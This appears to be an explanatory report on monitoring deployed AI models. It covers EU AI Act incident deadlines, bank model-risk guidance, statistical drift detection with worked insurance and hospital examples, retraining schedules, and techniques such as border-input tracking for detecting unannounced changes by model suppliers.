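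Article 73 applies after a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident to the authority as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authority.

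These deadlines are short for an organisation that reviews its figures once a month. They also mean the monitoring plan has to define a serious incident, because whoever sees a signal has to recognise when it might require a legal report. For example, EU law bars insurers from charging men and women different premiums. If a life insurer's pricing system did so, that would probably count as a serious incident, even if no customer had noticed.

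A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. The household claims assistant is probably exempt, as it is from the logging duties, but an insurer that also uses AI to price life cover may still need a plan of this kind.

### An example from banking

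US banks have long had official guidance on monitoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. Many articles still cite SR 11-7.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends much of what the insurer's plan contains. It says banks should set performance thresholds, name the people responsible for monitoring, and compare a model's outputs with real outcomes. They should also monitor models they buy from vendors, even when the vendor won't reveal the code or data. People who challenge a model's results need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. However, the guidance isn't enforceable, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with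 more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call new and rapidly evolving. If the insurer were a bank, the guidance would cover its fraud classifier but not its claims assistant. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems. The OCC follows an executive order in using the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

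According to the OCC (2026), a bank might base its controls on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so a bank that deploys a language model has advice about monitoring it but no fixed standard from either document.

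### Is monitoring worth the cost?

Some organisations will object that monitoring costs more than it is worth. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of significant costs, a shortage of qualified staff and procedures so slow that a study could take months to be approved. They also warned of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a claims manager whose bonus depends on a low number of alarms has an incentive to raise the alarm thresholds.

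The objection holds for some signals but not others. Reviewing 50 rejections a week takes about 12.5 hours, or €500 at €40 an hour. If 2% of them are wrong, the review finds one wrong rejection a week, which at the earlier estimate of €2,000 each more than covers its cost. Reviewing 50 referrals to claims handlers would also cost €500, but if 5% were needless, it would find only two or three, worth €20 each. The insurer should skip that review and ask claims handlers to tick a box when a referral was unnecessary.

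If the assistant improves until only 0.2% of its rejections are wrong, the weekly sample will include an error about once every ten weeks, and each error found will cost €5,000. The insurer could then sample fewer rejections, but it shouldn't stop sampling, because errors could later rise without changing the total number of rejections.

Monitoring effort should also depend on whether the insurer can undo the failure. A claims handler can correct a needless referral within minutes, and the insurer can reopen and pay a rejected claim, but it can't recall bank details that a stranger has read. A weekly report on misdirected letters would arrive too late for the people affected, so most of the money should go on the program that checks each recipient before a letter leaves. The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts a much lighter approach for low-stakes models, in which a bank identifies them,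 monitors their performance and watches for conditions that would make them more important.

For each signal, the insurer can ask what result would make someone act differently. If nobody can name one, it should stop collecting the signal. It should also log what staff do after each alarm. If ten alarms in a row lead to no action, either the threshold is wrong or staff have stopped checking the alarms, and the head of claims needs to find out which.

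## Detecting drift in inputs and results

The counts in a monitoring plan, such as the number of rejections, can't show on their own whether the system has got worse. The insurer needs to know what kinds of change can occur and which checks can detect each.

### Three kinds of change

X is the input, everything the model receives about a claim, and Y is the correct answer. P(X) describes how common each kind of claim is, P(Y) how often each answer is correct, and P(Y given X) how likely each answer is to be correct for a particular claim. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses these quantities to define three kinds of shift.

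| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | The insurer advertises to students, and claims for stolen laptops become more common |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Fraud doubles in a recession, but fraudulent claims look the same as before |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Sometimes P(X) | A court rules that slow leaks count as "sudden damage", so claims the insurer used to reject are now valid |

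Label shift can make a classifier's scores wrong even if it still ranks claims in the right order. If 2% of all insurance claims are fraudulent, a claim with facts that are ten times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones has a 17% chance of being fraudulent. If fraud rises to 4%, the chance is 29%, but a classifier trained before the rise will still give the claim a score of 0.17. By the same arithmetic, a claim that now has an 80% chance of being fraudulent will score only about 0.66, below the insurer's 0.70 threshold for an investigation.

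A real change often combines concept drift with a change in the inputs. For example, the rise in plumbers' prices that caused concept drift in the fraud classifier also changed the inputs, because the bills got larger.

### What input checks miss

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because the insurer has them immediately, whereas correct answers may take months to arrive. But after the court's ruling on slow leaks, customers send the same claims as before. P(X) hasn't changed, so no check of the inputs can detect the problem, however many claims it covers.

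*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a possible case of this in a hospital. Neither the model's six inputs nor the rate of severe thirst differed significantly between the original patients and a later group, yet the model overestimated the risk in the later group. That group had only 152 patients, so the test may have missed a small change in the inputs.

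Input checks can also raise alarms over harmless changes. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined a public set of 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted significantly between the earlier and later halves. But a fraud model's performance didn't consistently get worse.

Even so, input checks are worth having. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the Israeli health provider Clalit used a model to decide which chronic patients nurses should contact first. In 2023 a new laboratory kit began to shift the results of one blood test that the model used. Clalit detected the shift by monitoring the model's inputs, without having to wait for patients to end up in hospital.

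An alarm of this kind is a reason to investigate, since the statistic alone doesn't identify the cause, and different causes need different responses. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a shopping site where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The engineer should wait if a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the figures, retrain the model if a rival's sale has changed what younger users do, and repair the software if a software change has corrupted the data.

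### The population stability index

Banks commonly check for changed inputs with the population stability index. They divide an input into $k$ bins and compare the share of current cases in each bin, $P_j$, with the share in the reference data, $q_j$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

The insurer might choose four ranges of bill size that each held a quarter of past claims. A year later, larger bills are more common.

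| Bill | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €300 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| €300 to €600 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| €600 to €1,200 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Over €1,200 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |

The total is about 0.23. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The change here therefore counts as small, but an insurer whose share of bills over €1,200 had risen from 25% to 40% would be unlikely to consider it small.

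*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that these cut-offs are conventions that ignore both the number of cases and the number of bins. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of current cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of bins. With 100 claims in ten equal bins, chance alone will push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 claims, chance will push it above 0.002 less than 5% of the time, so a value of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, though the change may be too small to matter.

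An insurer can replace the conventional cut-off with one that fits its own data. It simulates many samples from the reference shares, each the same size as the sample being monitored, calculates the index for each, and takes the value that only 5% exceed. It still has to treat new categories separately, because a single houseboat claim makes the index infinite if the reference data contains no houseboats.

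Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest a measure that is easier to explain, the overlap between the two distributions. Adding up the smaller share in each row of the table gives an overlap of 80%.

### A two-sample test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples without dividing them into bins.

1. Take the bills from 1,000 reference claims and 1,000 claims from this month.
2. For every amount, calculate the share of bills at or below it in each sample.
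3. Find the amount at which the two shares differ most. If 50% of the old bills were at or below €600 but only 30% of the new ones are, the gap there is 20 percentage points.
4. Compare the largest gap with what chance would produce. With two samples of 1,000, chance produces a gap of more than about 6 points only 5% of the time.

With enough data, the test detects changes too small to matter, which is the opposite weakness to that of the index's fixed cut-offs. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%. An insurer should therefore decide how large a change would matter, as well as how confident it wants to be that a change occurred.

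### Adding up small deviations

The simple thresholds in the monitoring plan treat each week separately, so they waste the evidence from several slightly bad weeks in a row. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds it up. The insurer expects 100 rejections a week and wants to detect a rise to 120, so it sets an allowance halfway between them, at 110. Each week it adds the number of rejections above 110 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 25:

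$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 110)$$

If rejections over five weeks are 112, 118, 109, 124 and 121, the total goes from 2 to 10, 9, 23 and 34, and the alarm goes off in the fifth week, even though no single week reached the plan's threshold of 130. With these settings, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every nine years, roughly as often as the threshold of 130, but it detects a real rise to 120 a week in about three weeks on average instead of five.

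### Checking every day without constant false alarms

If an insurer tests 100 independent inputs every day at the 1% level, it will get at least one false alarm on 63% of days, because $1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$. Testing each input at the 0.01% level reduces this to about 1% of days but makes each test less sensitive. Testing a single input at the 1% level on 100 days also gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

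Some methods allow continuous checking from the start. A conformal test martingale, for example, treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

1. Score each new case by how strange it is, for instance by the difference between the predicted and actual repair cost.
2. Calculate its p-value, the share of all cases so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
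3. Start with €1 and bet on the next p-value. A bet on strange cases multiplies the money by $1 - (p - 0.5)$, so a p-value of 0.1 turns €1 into €1.40 and a p-value of 0.9 turns it into €0.60.
4. Keep betting with whatever money is left, and raise an alarm when it reaches €100.

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the average amount of money stays at €1 and the chance of *ever* reaching €100 is at most 1%, even if the insurer checks after every claim for 20 years. If strange cases become common, the money grows quickly. For example, fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn €1 into €111.

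Standard martingales also raise alarms over harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops a weighted version that adapts to mild covariate shifts. If the insurer gains more young customers, the method gives more weight to past claims from young customers when it calculates how unusual a new claim is. An alarm then means either that the relation between inputs and answers has changed or that the new inputs are too unfamiliar for reweighting to work. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the second does not, the likely cause is concept drift.

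In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 cases. The standard martingale method raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted version didn't. When the shift was harmful, the weighted method took 116 cases on average to detect it, against 537 for an earlier method that tracked errors directly. The standard martingale method was just as fast, so weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that its main theorem requires. The researchers later added it, and the correction doesn't affect these experiments. A bigger limitation for an insurer is that the weighted method needs the correct answer soon after each prediction.

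### When correct answers arrive late

Customers may take months to complain about a wrongful rejection. Last month's verdicts will therefore nearly always appear better than last year's, and a drift detector may register this as a fall in errors.

*Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million US mortgages, many of which were too recent to have defaulted yet. Models trained on the defaults so far always underestimated the default rates of the newest loans, typically by 59% to 66%. The paper also proved that more data can make this problem worse. ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, compares older and newer results and discards the older ones when the averages differ. With enough data, it will detect the difference caused by missing outcomes and keep only the newest, least complete group.

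The usual correction divides the count so far by the share of outcomes that have normally arrived by that point. If customers have won two complaints about last month's rejections, and a quarter of successful complaints are usually won within a month, the insurer should expect eight in total. This estimate is rough because one more successful complaint would raise it to 12. It also assumes that customers complain as quickly as they used to. If a new online form speeds up complaints, the estimate will show a rise in errors that hasn't occurred.

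For the mortgages, correcting for missing outcomes cut the models' errors by more than half after 2012 but only by 18% to 42% during the housing crisis. The correction also reduced ADWIN's false alarms of a falling default rate from 15 to between two and four, but the detector then missed more real changes. Yin and colleagues also preregistered tests of the correction on small-business loans and US civil court cases, where it cut errors by 73% and 91% respectively. These results are stronger evidence than the mortgage results, many of which come from analyses they chose after seeing the data.

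### When correct answers never arrive

Most customers never complain, so the insurer has to check their claims another way. An audit sample, such as the weekly second opinion on 50 rejections, is the most reliable option, provided that the insurer picks claims at random and the auditor is right. A small sample also provides little information about small groups, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can hide a decline among particular patients.

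A proxy measure, such as how often claims handlers overrule the assistant, is easier to observe than the error rate and usually moves with it. The insurer has to assume this relationship stays the same. If handlers get busier and overrule fewer verdicts, the proxy will improve while the errors remain.

Engineers can also estimate performance from the model's own probabilities. If the fraud classifier flags 100 claims with an average score of 0.80, about 80 of them should be fraudulent. This method takes almost no extra work and can work well under covariate shift, but it assumes that a score of 0.80 still means an 80% chance of fraud. Concept drift breaks that assumption, so the estimate may stay at 80 while the true number falls to 50. Engineers can check whether the scores still match the actual fraud rate by occasionally auditing a sample of claims.

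### When decisions change the answers

Investigators examine only claims that the classifier scores above 0.70. If fraudsters learn to submit claims that score 0.60, the insurer pays those claims and records them as honest. The share of investigated claims that prove fraudulent may not change, so the classifier appears to work as well as before. When engineers retrain it, it learns from those mislabelled claims to give similar ones even lower scores.

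The insurer can break this feedback loop by also investigating a random 1% of the claims below the threshold. If 98,000 claims a year fall below it and 20 of the 980 investigated are fraudulent, the insurer is probably missing about 2,000 frauds a year.

Decisions based on a prediction can also change the outcome. A hospital model might correctly predict that a patient will get worse, and a nurse might then prevent it. The prediction is then recorded as a false alarm. The more effectively staff act on the model's predictions, the less accurate it appears, and retraining on these records would train it to classify patients who need help as safe. Recording who received extra care at least lets engineers analyse those patients separately.

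### How much deployed models get worse

An often-quoted study by Vela and colleagues found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against treating this figure as the share of medical tools that will get worse. More recent studies report declines ranging from almost none to severe.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict who will die or go into hospital within 90 days, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who did die or go into hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, adding about 18,000 false positives. Yet accuracy was 89.9% in both years, and the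 area under the curve (AUROC) also remained stable. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Label shift explains most of this decline. Deaths and hospital stays fell from 3.76% of all patients to 2.97%, while the model caught about 48% of them in both years. If a hospital system always flags a tenth of its patients and fewer patients become ill, more of the flags will be wrong. That effect alone would reduce the 18.3% to about 14.5%. Flagging fewer patients could have helped, but retraining could have done little. Some of the false positives may also have been patients who stayed out of hospital because the flag led to care.

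Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the pandemic, so performance did not decline steadily with age. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* likewise found that an emergency department model got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022. A Hong Kong study, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, trained each model on a single year of data and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data still had an AUROC of 0.85, and the best model was trained on data from 2013 rather than 2017.

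A model's probabilities often deteriorate more than its ranking does, so a hospital that monitors only AUROC, a measure of ranking, can underestimate the problem. Guan and colleagues describe an older study of seven kidney injury models over nine years, in which the ranking remained stable but the predicted risks became increasingly inaccurate. The more recent *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a similar pattern. Between 2019 and 2024, an unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799, while its error in forecasting daily bed needs rose from 2.7 to 10.6.

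Fraud models may get worse faster than other models because fraudsters adapt. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 scores of several fraud detectors fell by 24% to 30% over four successive periods. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that are correct. Retraining reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Dasari found that retraining a model on a regular schedule usually worked better than waiting for a drift alarm. The study used 3,933 simulated runs, including some on network attacks and consumer loans, and limited the number of retrainings under each policy. On artificial data, the schedule beat the alarms by 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy after sudden or gradual drift. Alarms did slightly better only when the data kept switching between two states, and that difference could have been due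 to chance.

The alarms performed worse because they went off at the wrong times. A simple error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrainings on noise before any drift occurred, while ADWIN often failed to detect gradual drift. When the model was instead updated slightly after every new case, no retraining policy made a practical difference. Dasari tested only a simple linear model and assumed that correct answers arrive immediately, which rarely happens in fraud or credit cases.

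Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their alarm compared the model's outputs on old and new patients, so it didn't need data on who had died. Updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. They reported an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe because the unchanged model would have had to be close to guessing. They also tuned the alarm's settings on their own data. Updating after an alarm may still be better, because an alarm that doesn't wait for outcomes can react sooner to a sudden shock.

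The best interval also depends on money. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that it depends on the costs of retraining and of mistakes, and on how the model will perform in future. In a simple case, retraining costs $R$, each error costs $L$, and the number of extra errors per month grows by $g$ every month until the next retraining. The cheapest interval in months is then

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{gL}}$$

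If retraining and testing cost €9,000, each error costs €2,000 and drift raises the monthly number of errors by one each month, the insurer should retrain every three months. In the study of children's admissions, monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly retraining, so a hospital could save three-quarters of the work.

Retraining can also make a model worse. If a software fault has corrupted the inputs, the retrained model will learn from the corrupted data and may fail when someone repairs the fault. A classifier retrained on claims from one stormy month may perform badly in a dry one. Subasri and colleagues found that training too long on new data made their model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. A credit model retrained on recent loans that haven't had time to default will learn that new borrowers are safe.

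A sensible policy is to retrain both on a schedule and in response to alarms, but to look for the cause before retraining. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out such a policy for a test that identifies drug-resistant bacteria. The developers plan to retrain the model every six months and after any alert, but to deploy the new version only if it performs at least as well as the current one on recent cases. An insurer that copies this rule should compare the models on claims old enough for most complaints to have arrived. Otherwise, it may approve the model whose mistakes take longer to discover.

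## Detecting changes made by a model's supplier

The insurer's assistant can start giving different verdicts on the same claims even if nobody at the insurer has changed the system. The insurer sends each claim to a model by name, and the supplier controls what runs under that name.

### What can change behind a name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes changes at several layers. A supplier can retrain the model or quantize it (store its numbers with fewer digits to save money). It can also edit hidden instructions, add a safety filter, cut the computation allowed for reasoning or send some requests to a different model. New hardware or serving software can shift the scores slightly through rounding.

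Some model names are aliases, which suppliers deliberately move from one version to the next. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Suppliers can also redirect requests for a name that includes a version number. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026.

Version pinning means requesting a fixed version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, instead of whichever is current. All nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions. Only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published which version each alias currently pointed to.

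Pinning usually fixes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but not everything around them. Facchini found that only Anthropic promised without restrictions that a pinned model would stay the same, and even that promise didn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Output can also depend on which company hosts the model. Together AI discloses that it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format, while Groq, which serves the same weights, doesn't disclose its format.

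Facchini also tested a pinned version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. In each test, the model answered 5,400 requests to decide how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same, but the founders' names and universities varied. By the second test, the extra money for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine measured effects had changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant under the strictest statistical test. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change. This is fairly good evidence that the pinned version's behaviour changed, but not enough to tell whether OpenAI changed the model or how it served it.

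### The 2023 ChatGPT study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 did much better in June than in March. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

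*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, argued that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All the numbers in the original test were prime. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June one called almost all of them composite. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes, so a change in the model's usual guess looked like a collapse in ability. The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that included composites, and 51% is about what a model would score on an even mix by always giving the same answer.

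The study's coding test had a similar flaw. The June model added text around its programs, and the researchers counted an answer as a failure if it didn't run exactly as given, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

The critique is convincing about ability, but it offers a deployer little reassurance. If the insurer's software expects the single word "pay" and an updated model writes "I would pay this claim", the software may fail even though the model's judgement is as good as before. The critics also warned that such changes make it hard to build reliable products. The study compared two separately named versions, so it showed how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but not that a pinned version had changed.

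### Change detection as a hypothesis test

Let $P$ be the distribution of answers to a prompt on the day the insurer accepted the system, and $Q$ the distribution today. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$ for every prompt. The insurer sees only samples from each distribution, and because answers vary even when the system hasn't changed, one different answer is weak evidence of a change. A good test rarely raises a false alarm, rarely misses a real change and is cheap enough to run often.

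*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared three tests on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. The table shows each test's AUROC, which measures how well it tells the altered copies from the originals, and the cost of checking one model hourly at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Approach | What the test sends | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
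| Repeating a benchmark | 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing distributions of answers | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Tracking token probabilities | The letter "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the benchmark and for token probabilities overlap, so the clearest difference between the two methods is cost. Unlike token probabilities, a benchmark measures whether answers are right, but a small change to a model rarely alters answers the model was nearly certain of.

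Comparing distributions can cost much less than the table shows if the answers are short. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model tends to pick some options more often than others, so the frequencies of its choices can help identify it. With 250 requests, costing less than five cents, the test clearly distinguished between 16 models. But replacing a whole model is easier to detect than altering it slightly, and the test sometimes raised an alarm when only the instructions or settings had changed.

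If the model is open-weight, the insurer can compare the supplier's answers with those from a copy it runs itself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with ordinary-looking prompts, so a dishonest supplier would find it hard to recognise the test.

Token probabilities contain more information than the chosen token. In log-probability tracking, the auditor sends "x" several times, asks for one token of output, and receives the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate with rounding, so the auditor averages them for each token. With averages $\bar a_i$ before and $\bar b_i$ now for $n$ tokens, the test statistic is

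$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\bar a_i-\bar b_i|$$

To estimate how often chance would produce an $S$ this large, the auditor pools the old and new responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular supplier) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method requires log-probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them.

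### Border-input tracking

An insurer that sees only the text of a model's answers can look for prompts on which the model is almost undecided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs and uses them to detect changes in the model.

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at temperature zero or the lowest the API allows.
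2. Keep those for which the first token of the answer varied.
3. Send five of these border inputs 50 times each and record how often each token appears.
4. At every later check, send each of the five three times.
5. Compare the new frequencies with the recorded ones, and average the differences over the five prompts.

If two tokens lead and their scores differ by $\delta$, softmax gives the first a probability of

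$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01 relative to the second's. The table shows the first token's probability before and after the update for two prompts, one where the scores were tied and one where the first token already led by 1.

| Temperature | Tied prompt | Prompt with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | Over 99.99% both times |
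| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% both times |
| 0.001 | 50% → over 99.99% | 100% both times |

At a very low temperature, the tiny update collapses the tie onto one token but has no visible effect on the other prompt. The reason is that the earlier formula for a small shift becomes $\Delta p \approx p(1-p)/T \times \text{shift}$ at temperature $T$, while the random variation in a single answer has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The square of the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to

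$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

For a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter as $T$ approaches zero, so the ratio grows without limit. With any lead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $T^2$, so the ratio falls to zero.

Exact ties should be very rare, but computers round the scores, and varying server conditions can flip a near-tie. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on roughly three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. If a supplier offers fully deterministic output, the insurer doesn't need border inputs, because any difference in a repeated answer means something has changed.

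Several prompts are necessary because three answers to one prompt are a small sample. When two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

In a controlled test on nine small open models, border-input tracking reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only the text of the answers reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Border-input tracking often detected even a single step of extra training, with an AUROC of 0.87.

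Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days, counting a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. One matched a public changelog entry by Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Two others may have been related to another entry in the same changelog, and the remaining five had no public explanation.

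Eight changes in 23 days would be a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.9 in the log-probability study. Neither figure is a good forecast for the insurer, because the two studies defined a change differently and the border-input study covered only cheap endpoints. In the log-probability study, the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the first token of the model's response to some odd prompts has changed. A test that can detect a single training step will also detect many changes that don't affect how the model handles insurance claims. It can miss important changes, such as a new safety filter that blocks only claims mentioning an assault.

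Hidden reasoning can block the test. On two endpoints, the API returned the answer but not the reasoning before it, so Chauvin and colleagues couldn't see the first token the model wrote. Where the API returns the reasoning, they could use its first token, but the insurer may have to pay for extra reasoning tokens.

Border inputs also can't show whether the supplier was serving the right model to begin with, as *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out. If a reseller substituted a cheaper model before the insurer's first test, the tie may never break. After a real change, the insurer may have to find new border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids that search by using the same ordinary prompts for every model.

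The insurer should therefore use border inputs as a cheap daily alarm and keep its own test claims for judging whether a change matters. After an alarm, an engineer should first repeat the check and confirm that nobody at the insurer has edited the instructions, settings or database. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that changing the model and its instructions together is especially risky, and recommends testing each separately first, so the engineer should leave the instructions alone until the cause is clear.

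The insurer should then rerun the acceptance tests. Suppose two runs of the 300 test claims before release disagreed on nine verdicts. If today's run disagrees with the release run on 12, the change probably doesn't matter much. If it disagrees on 30, and most of those went from "pay" to "reject", the insurer should send all proposed rejections to claims handlers while it investigates. The 0.1% bound came from testing the old version on 3,000 valid claims, so the insurer has to repeat that test too before relying on the bound for the new version.

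The tests should cover every outcome that matters, because an update can shift a problem from one outcome to another. In Facchini's experiment, DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor, tested a year later, gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap between elite-university founders and others in how often they got any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

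The insurer should also ask the supplier what changed, and include the time of the first alarm, the version name and a few answers that differ. The researchers who asked got no useful reply, but a paying customer may get one, especially if the contract obliges the supplier to answer.

### Notice and retirement terms

Facchini compared the notice that suppliers say they give before retiring a generally available model with what they did in recent cases.

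| Supplier | Stated notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None to compare |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. These notice periods are in documentation that the suppliers can edit, and none of the standard contracts guaranteed a stable model or a fixed notice period before a particular model changed.

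The insurer should therefore negotiate its own terms. If it needs ten weeks to test a new version, adjust the instructions and run a trial, 60 days' notice is too short. The contract should require the supplier to keep the old version available alongside the new one for at least those ten weeks, so that the insurer can run the same claims through both.

The contract should also define changes to include more than new weights. Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators require suppliers to disclose changes to instructions, filters, routing, tools and reasoning budgets within a fixed period. An insurer could put the same list in its contract. A supplier can reasonably object that it can't wait months to fix a security hole, so the contract could let it make urgent changes immediately if it reports them the same day.

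Every API response should include the exact model version, so that the insurer can save it with the claim. The insurer still has to trust the supplier to report the version correctly, since Abraham and Bucknall found no developer whose customers could verify that they were using the model in its published safety tests. Stronger proof is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, so customers can check that they are still using the version they tested.

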